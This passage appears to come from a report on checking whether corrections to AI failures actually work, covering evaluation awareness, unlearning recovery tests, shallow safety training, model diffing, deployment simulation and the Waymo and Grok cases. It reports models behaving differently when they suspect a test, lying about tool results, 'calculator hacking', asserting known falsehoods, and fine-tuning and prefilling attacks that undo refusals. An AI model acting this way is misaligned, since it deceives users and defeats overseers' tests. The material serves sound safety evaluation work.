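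The alternative is to make the test harder to recognize. OpenAI turned failures from real internal use of a long-running agent into tests, and found that improvements on them led to safer behavior once the model was in use. This is encouraging evidence for building tests from real incidents. However, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an article on a later OpenAI publication, reports that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. A model can even recognize a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. More realistic tests also need a new baseline, because models would have recognized the old test at a different rate.

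Tests are hardest to make realistic where realism matters most. A tester can copy questions about tenancy law from real users, who ask them every day. But few real conversations give a model a chance to blackmail an executive, and a scenario written to provide one tends to look like a test.

### When the model does worse in the test

Developers can check a test by comparing its results with behavior in similar real situations. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI that did this for six models. The researchers compared the results of a test of whether a model respects warnings while it works with behavior in similar situations in anonymized records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

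All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 percent of cases in the test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use. Their greater suspicion in the test did not make them look safer.

This is probably because they often misunderstood what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. The rate was only 22.8 percent when the model guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, presumably because it mistook the warning for an attack.

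A correction could raise this score just by improving the model's guesses. Suppose that in every attempt the model makes one of these two guesses, and retraining raises the share of correct guesses from 50 to 90 percent. The success rate would rise from 42 to 57 percent, even though the model responds to each guess as it did before. The formula at the start of the section treats all recognized tests alike, as does any measure that records only whether the model suspected a test, so a developer may also have to record what the model thought the test was measuring.

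Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Comparison with real traffic is also harder for a corrected model, which has no real traffic before its release. The developer can measure the gap only for the old model and has to assume that the corrected model has the same one. That assumption fails if the correction changes how often the model recognizes the test.

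### Are clean results still evidence?

Some critics think that a clean safety assessment of a capable model now proves very little. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a more limited criticism of Anthropic, arguing that the company underestimates evaluation awareness, that monitors of written reasoning miss thoughts that are never written down, and that graders from the same model family may share the same blind spots. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, without claiming that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

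Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model said too often that it was being tested. Anthropic's decision about Haiku 4.5 rested on the same reasoning. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, even though awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 32 percent of that model's audits. The verdict may still be right, but supporting it requires measuring what the model does when that awareness is low.

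Others think that assessments remain informative if developers measure and vary the model's awareness of being tested. Their best case is Sonnet 4.5, which committed no financial crimes even with that awareness suppressed and did far better than Sonnet 4 at avoiding sabotage. thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved in tests it could not distinguish from real requests. thezvi concluded that awareness had some effect in many places but was not the main cause of the improvement.

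Assessments also continue to find faults. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often asserts things it knows to be false when a system prompt tells it to. This shows that tests can reveal some faults even when a model knows it is being tested. It is weaker evidence that a clean result can be trusted, because a model could hide the failures it knows testers are looking for and still show the ones it doesn't recognize as failures.

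The two views conflict less than they seem to, since both would trust a clean result more if the developer had varied the model's awareness of being tested and found the same behavior. Critics have the better argument for now, because the newest published figures show how often awareness influences Claude's choices but provide little information about the effect. How much this matters depends on the failure being tested. To check whether the legal assistant still invents citations, a tester can use real questions from lawyers that contain no hint of a test, so a clean result keeps most of its value. The backdating test needs an invented office and a convenient opportunity to cheat, so a lower failure rate is good evidence only if the old and corrected models were about equally suspicious that they were being tested.

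## Can evidence from inside the model show that the failure is gone?

The tests so far measure a model's answers, which can change when somebody trains it again. Suppose the law firm fine-tunes the corrected assistant on the firm's memos to teach it their style. The memos cite only real decisions, but afterward the assistant invents cases as often as it did before the correction. In that case, the correction had only suppressed whatever produced the invented cases. It was still in the weights, and the new training undid the suppression.

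Most research on this distinction comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Write Y for the answer, θ for the model's weights and U for the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if

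I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different if the true answer had been the other year. A model that has only learned to avoid giving the date does not meet this condition, although it may pass every test of its answers. Nobody can calculate I for a large model, so researchers have to estimate it by experiment.

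### What black-box tests cannot certify

In a black-box test, the tester sees a model's inputs and outputs but not its weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that no such test can guarantee how a model will behave after its next update.

They start with a set O of forbidden pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a request for a bomb recipe paired with a working recipe. A model is O-aligned if it never produces a forbidden output. Somebody then updates the model on a dataset V, which changes the weights from θ to

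θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here L is the model's error on V, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The model is V-robust if it remains O-aligned after one such step of any size.

The theorem covers any network that meets some standard regularity conditions, and any non-empty O and V, even if V is harmless and unrelated to O. According to the theorem, an O-aligned model need not be V-robust, and no black-box test can certify that a model is V-robust, even with unlimited questions.

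The proof relies on the fact that models with different weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. For example, a toy program that multiplies its input by two stored numbers returns the input unchanged if the numbers are 1 and 1, or if they are 10 and 0.1. No input can distinguish the two versions. But training changes each number in proportion to the other one. Suppose a training step subtracts from each number 0.01 times the other. The first version's numbers become 0.99 and 0.99, and its output falls by about 2 percent. The second version's numbers become 9.999 and 0, so its output is always zero.

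Bakman and colleagues do the same with the last two layers of a network, which multiply their input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. They replace these with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A, where A is any matrix that has an inverse. The outputs stay the same, because

(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁

The response to training does change, and they show how to choose A so that one step on V makes the network produce a forbidden output they choose. According to a second theorem, which Bakman and colleagues also state in a workshop abstract, a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden pairs in a network with a hidden layer of h units, so larger networks can hide more of them.

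The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. To find out whether language models can be this fragile, the researchers trained two small models to answer well with their current weights and badly after one training step on 32 harmless examples. The fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to 95.4 percent of the harmful requests in one test set before that step and to 8.5 percent after it. The ordinary version went from 97.5 to 97.3 percent. When the step used school mathematics problems instead, the fragile version still answered safely 92.3 percent of the time.

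Bakman and colleagues do not claim that this extreme fragility commonly arises by itself. Their proof requires the fragile model to behave exactly like the original, but their fragile language models didn't, so broader testing might have exposed them. For a developer with an ordinary corrected model, the theorem means only that clean answers don't settle what an update would do. The direct way to find out is to make an update and test again.

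### Retraining the model to see what comes back

In a recovery test, the developer briefly trains a copy of the corrected model and measures the failure again. It is hard to choose training data that could uncover the failure but not teach it.

Deeb and Roger solved this for facts. They collected multiple-choice questions about facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help a model to date another, so a large improvement on the remaining questions means that the model still had the knowledge. They measure the improvement by

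recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods tested. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that guesses will get about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent, which is 81 percent of the way from guessing to the original score. Even so, the methods had suppressed most of the facts instead of removing them.

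The result was different for made-up birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, which may be little better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. An experiment that trains a failure into a model and then corrects it may therefore overstate how thoroughly the correction would remove a failure that dates from the model's original training.

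They also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent. A low recovery rate still doesn't prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't uncover the others.

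A few examples might teach any model to invent court cases, because this is a habit rather than a fact. A developer who retrains the legal assistant on invented cases therefore needs to train a model that never had the failure in the same way, and check whether the corrected model starts inventing cases sooner. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this kind of comparison for unlearning, using a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. If the developer has no such model, retraining on harmless data, such as the firm's memos, is a better test because it is less likely to teach the failure itself.

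### Recovery rates in 2025 and 2026

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared retraining with clever prompts as ways to recover knowledge a model had been made to forget. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which changed the weights or internal activity. The table shows the accuracy of the original model and four of the unlearned models on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent.

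| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. It had the best overall score for forgetting the biology while keeping other abilities. Prompts recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, but tampering recovered about nine-tenths of it. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

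TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, has a low score that makes it look like the exception, but the score may only reflect general damage, because the TAR model struggled to write fluently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) deals with this by measuring internal changes related to the forgotten subject separately from general damage. A developer running a recovery test can get similar protection by also measuring unrelated abilities.

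Newer unlearning methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored far better than competing methods at forgetting facts about fictitious authors, but it still performed worse when the researchers retrained the model on those facts.

Knowledge that a model never had is much harder to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The results suggest what a recovery test looks like when the knowledge is really absent. But filtering requires training a new model, so it is rarely a practical way to correct an existing one. The filtered models could also still use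 dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Refusals are no more durable than unlearning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defenses, against nine kinds of attack. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful, and considered only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most a tenth. Under the most effective of these attacks, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. Most of the attacks trained the model on harmful answers, which can teach compliance as well as uncover it, so the scores measure how easily someone can undo a refusal, not how much of the old behavior remained.

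Attacks that used smaller amounts of harmful data were easier to resist. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps with 2 percent harmful data, a defense called Booster, tuned against that attack, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack produced scores of at least 0.82 against every version of the two defenses they tuned. A correction might therefore survive a few bad examples in a customer's data but fail against a determined attacker.

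The evidence on training with harmless data is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that it made models more harmful, though less so than training with malicious data. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model on Wikipedia text, while the filtered models were unaffected. By contrast, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few related samples fully restored knowledge in unlearned models, but unrelated samples did not. Training on biology also brought back knowledge about hacking. A developer should therefore run the recovery test with both unrelated text and related text that doesn't contain the failure itself.

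### Corrections that change only the first words

One reason safety training is easy to undo is that it may change only the beginning of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each in light of what it has already written. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training often has its effect mainly on the first few tokens, such as "I can't help with that". The usual way to see this is to compare the models before and after training at each position t in the answer. If p(w) is the probability that the trained model gives to a token w at that position, and q(w) is the probability that the earlier model gives it, the difference between them is

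D(t) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

In shallow training, D is large for the first few tokens and close to zero afterward. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, such as "Sure, here are the steps", to get past the part that training changed. The model then continues much as it would have before the training.

The legal assistant may have the same weakness if the correction mainly taught it to open with "I found no decision on this point". To test this, a tester could start the answer with "The leading case is" and let the assistant continue. If it invents a case as often as the old model does with the same opening, the correction changed little beyond the first words.

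Later papers explain why the effect of training stops so early in the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to the training signal being concentrated in the first tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for two common training methods. Once an answer begins harmfully, its later words follow naturally from the earlier ones, and training does little to change their probabilities.

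Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the probabilities of the first tokens, which makes the existing safeguard harder to erase. Researchers have also tried to extend the effect deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages and measures how much this lowers the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 2.7 times as large as with standard training, and the models resisted prefilling better.

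Partway through a model's answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at that marker separates harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than its activity at the last word it wrote, and the separation becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. A model can therefore contain a usable signal that its answer is harmful and still keep writing it.

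*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described safety training in current models as shallow. Its remedy has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. The paper reports that the training also made the reply itself more resistant. But overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, so a tester should try that attack as well as the old one.

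### Looking for traces with a probe

Researchers use probes to look for evaluation awareness, and they can also use them to look for traces of a failure. The developer trains a probe on the old model's internal activity to recognize a pattern associated with the failure, then checks whether the corrected model still has that pattern.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which a probe found signs of a memorized secret that tests of outputs had missed. Researchers edited a model's weights so that it stopped producing the secret. After fifty steps of training on background text, the model still gave the secret a probability below 0.3 percent. A developer relying on these results would have concluded that the secret was gone, but the probe still had a perfect score on the edited model, and one training step on the secret restored it. The unedited model needed two steps to reach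 the same threshold, and other edits took three to reverse.

A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger point out that probes had failed to reach high accuracy on models treated with the unlearning method RMU, yet jailbreaks could still extract the information those models were meant to forget. A probe reads the model's activations on particular inputs, so it can miss knowledge that is in the weights but inactive on those inputs. It can also find information that the model no longer uses.

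### Comparing the model before and after

A probe detects only what the developer trained it to detect. Model diffing searches more broadly by comparing two versions of a model to discover what training changed. One tool, the crosscoder, learns a dictionary of features from both models at once. Features are patterns of internal activity that recur across many texts, and each has a separate strength in each model. A feature that is strong in the old legal assistant and nearly absent in the corrected one may be part of what the correction removed. If all the old features remain and a new one has appeared, the correction may be suppressing the failure.

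Such comparisons can detect subtle changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of narrow training in the differences between two models' internal activity. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token, and can detect signs of what a model was trained to do even on text unrelated to that training. These results show that diffing can find what training added. A developer verifying a correction also wants to know what remains of the old behavior, which is harder to determine.

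The dictionary can also create differences that aren't real. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a test on a toy model whose shared and exclusive features were known in advance. A pattern that researchers had attributed to differences between models appeared with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 real features, but disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 features. At least part of the pattern came from how the dictionary was trained, so a developer who saw it in a real model could not tell from it what the correction had done. The null test in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) helps guard against this by running the comparison on models with no meaningful difference and checking that it finds none.

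Even a real and large internal change is hard to interpret. In the TRIAGE study, models that had changed more in the parts related to the forgotten subject tended to recover more of it when retrained, with a correlation of 0.65 across 11 models. This may be partly because some methods had done almost nothing, which left those models with little to recover. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a large change as proof of removal, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also rejects that interpretation.

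Examining a model's internals isn't always worth the extra effort, either. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler method, in which a language model describes how two models' behavior differs, did about as well as one based on internal features. The simpler method would probably be enough to find unexpected side effects of a correction, but it can't detect a suppressed failure that never shows up in the answers.

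### Where suppression may be enough

A developer may not need to remove the failure from the model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. If a company keeps its model's weights private and offers no fine-tuning, its users can send prompts but can't retrain the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that today's deployed models do not learn from their users, so a test result stays valid until the next update, when the developer can test again. On this view, it doesn't matter to the law firm whether the tendency to invent cases is gone from the weights, as long as it never affects an answer.

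This is a good argument for the legal assistant, but it depends on the developer repeating the tests after every update, which outsiders may be unable to check. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* points out that public documentation does not consistently identify which version a company tested, which version it is serving, or which changes lead to a new evaluation. The argument also fails if the weights leak or the company later lets customers fine-tune the model. It never holds for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain a copy.

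Suppressed knowledge can matter even when the weights stay private, because a new kind of prompt may bring it out. Che and colleagues found that models that were easier to break by tampering also tended to be easier to break with prompts. Fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more than the best of their five prompt attacks, so the fine-tuning results can serve as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. That is a good reason to run a recovery test even on a private model when the suppressed knowledge is dangerous biology. A developer correcting invented citations could reasonably spend the same effort on more held-out questions instead.

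## What does behavior after release show that earlier tests missed?

The lawyers who use the corrected assistant will ask it things that nobody thought to test. Their conversations are the only direct evidence of how often it fails in real use, but some clients may have received invented cases by the time the developer has that evidence. OpenAI has tried to get similar evidence before release by reusing people's conversations with the previous model, a method it calls deployment simulation.

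### Replaying old conversations

In the method Williams and colleagues describe, the developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cuts each one off after a message from the user. For example, one might end where a lawyer has rejected the assistant's first two cases and asked for a third. The new model then writes the next reply in place of the old model's.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior the developer was not yet tracking. The developer adds any important ones to the list, settles the grading instructions for every item and counts the failures. If 30 of 100,000 replies contain an invented case, the forecast for real use is 30 per 100,000. The developer then freezes the forecasts and the graders, because changing either after seeing the real rates could make any forecast look accurate. After the release, the developer runs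 the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecasts.

Only one reply in each conversation is new, so the replay can't show how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about tool results. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

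### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared deployment simulation with one of OpenAI's older tests, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The older test covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three successive updates, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92 percent), while the older test did so in 7 (54 percent).

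In five cases only one method predicted correctly, and in all five it was simulation. Three of these concerned extremism, where the older test had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but no better on average. They were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. That is somewhat encouraging for verifying corrections, since a correction is meant to change a rate considerably.

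The forecasts were blind, but the final ones were made after GPT-5.4 was released. The team improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The original forecasts, from March, were also no more accurate than assuming no change.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as failures per 100,000 replies.

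| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

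OpenAI would have learned from the first forecast that lying about tools was about to triple. The last two forecasts were wrong in the way that matters most to someone verifying a correction. A developer who had tried to stop the model from stating false facts would have concluded from the simulation that the rate of false statements had halved, when it was about to rise by a fifth.

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehavior that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. When they later simulated that release, the audit found the behavior, so it would have revealed the problem before any user encountered it. But the researchers call this limited evidence of what the audit can detect, because it is a single, fairly common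 behavior. For GPT-5.4, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was 21 times too low. It implied an 85 percent fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the actual rate more than tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things than they did with the old one. It can also be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

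forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay / real rate)

In the first ratio, only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same model, so a value far from 1 means the replay differs from the live product. The largest errors came mainly from the second ratio. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

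The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, which was not the software ChatGPT uses. They have since addressed this, but checking whether the change was enough requires another comparison with real traffic.

Tools are a more lasting problem. A programming agent may read files, run code and send requests over a network, and those files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees programming with Codex. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

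To test how realistic the simulated runs were, the researchers showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it used all of them, about the same as guessing.

The replays also give a model little reason to suspect that it is being tested, a suspicion that can distort a comparison between the old and corrected models. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.1 percent of the replays and 5.4 percent of the real conversations as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent.

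### Common failures and rare ones

A replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including an example. The audit may also miss a single example. When planning their search for new misbehavior in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would reliably detect a behavior only if it appeared at least ten times. This is the main reason their detection limit of 0.003 percent required about 700,000 real conversations.

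More old conversations wouldn't help if none of them gave the system an opportunity to fail in this way. When the legal assistant first gains the ability to file documents, no earlier conversation can show whether it would backdate one. The most severe failures are often of this kind, so the developer still needs honeypot evaluations and red-teaming to look for them.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the corrected model to a small share of users and expands access only if nothing goes wrong, which limits the harm if the correction fails. If the developer chooses the first users at random, it can also compare the old and corrected models fairly, because both are in use during the same weeks and a sudden rush of difficult questions would affect both. The comparison still depends on what the developer measures, as OpenAI found when users in its A/B test of GPT-4o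 gave flattering answers good ratings.

The first stage is often too small to detect a rare failure. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers in its first week without inventing a case, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Once everyone has the corrected model, the developer can collect far more answers, but no group is still using the old model for comparison. The developer can then only compare this month with an earlier one, and the two may differ in ways unrelated to the correction.

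A change in who uses an assistant can change its overall failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. For example, an assistant might invent a case in 10 percent of its answers about criminal law and 1 percent of its answers about tenancy. If 30 percent of the questions concern criminal law and the rest concern tenancy, it fails 3.7 percent of the time overall. If a criminal-law firm then cancels its subscription and the criminal-law share falls to 5 percent, the overall rate drops to about 1.5 percent, although the assistant is no better at either subject. The developer can avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement by comparing the rates for each subject separately, or by weighting the new rates according to the old mix of questions.

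Such shifts may be common. In OpenAI's data, the typical misbehavior varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so Williams and colleagues can't say how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, one good week after a correction is weak evidence that it worked.

Another difference is in how many failures people report. The number of complaints that reach the developer is

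complaints = answers × failure rate × share of failures reported

If the assistant invents a case in 1 percent of 100,000 answers and lawyers report a fifth of those errors, the developer receives 200 complaints. If the developer then announces that the problem is fixed, and lawyers check citations less often and report only a twentieth, complaints fall to 50 even though the assistant hasn't changed. News coverage can increase complaints even as a failure becomes rarer, because it prompts people to look for it. A developer can avoid both problems by grading a random sample of all answers, whether or not anyone complained about them.

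That sample is useful only if the same grader scores conversations from before and after the correction. OpenAI had changed its graders after publishing GPT-5's original results, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute the model's scores on Challenging Prompts to compare them with later ones. A developer who wants a better grader should keep some conversations from before the correction and grade both periods with the new version.

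### What outsiders can check

People outside the company can't sample its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance. Estimates from the replays were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. This is accurate enough to detect a large change in a common failure. But the method requires access to both models, and a company may withdraw the old one when it releases the corrected one.

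Outsiders can also test the released product or keep their own records of its failures. They did so in two prominent cases, one involving cars and the other a chatbot.

### Waymo and the school buses

In 2025, Waymo robotaxis began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. A software release in August had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses predated the release but caused this behavior only after it, so the failure was a regression.

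Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. The company wrote a fix, tested it and installed it in stages between November 5 and 17, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on December 10. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

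The school district in Austin, Texas, could check this claim because all 519 of its buses had cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that a program picks out possible violations in the footage, a contractor's staff filter them, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. This process was in place before the fix and does not depend on Waymo, so it works much like an unchanged grader.

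School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district found five violations in the two weeks after November 5. These are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not have it until November 17, but the later violations are stronger evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) puts the district's count at 20 as of December 1, and FOX 7 Austin lists four more, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12.

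In early December, the district also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, where the company tested two cars for four hours. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Tests in a parking lot may not reproduce the traffic and street layouts in which the cars fail.

Waymo said it had seen material improvement since the update, and the Austin figures neither confirm nor refute this. The district had counted about 19 violations in the first three months of the school year, or roughly three every two weeks. At that pace, there would have been about nine violations in the six or so school weeks between the end of the installation and mid-January, but there were about five. Even if the fix had done nothing, a count that low would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. The cars may also have encountered more or fewer buses than before.

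One of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a car that stopped for a school bus on January 12 and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software fix could have worked as intended and still not prevented this. The January case counts against the correction if the target failure is passing a stopped school bus, which is what matters to the children, but not if it is wrongly concluding that the car is blocking a bus.

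Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that ten months later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

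Most of the 24 incidents in Austin came before the fix, so the agency must have counted many others. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, says that the filing keeps the totals confidential. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the failure has become rarer. The installation ended about 13 weeks after the August release, and the query came about 51 weeks after that. If 40 of 100 incidents happened in those 13 weeks and 60 in the next 51, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly number would have dropped by more than 60 percent.

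Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying this happens thousands of times a week, but comparing periods would require a precise count for each. The evidence does show that Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after the fix was in place.

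Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. But not every failure leads to a citation. The first known case, in September 2025, did not, and Waymo knew about it only from its own monitoring.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, drew worldwide criticism around the start of 2026 for editing photos of women and children to undress them. The company first restricted image generation only on the social network X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by January 9, most X users needed a paid subscription to make images with Grok there, but people could still make them without one in the separate Grok app. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on January 14, X announced technical measures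 to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

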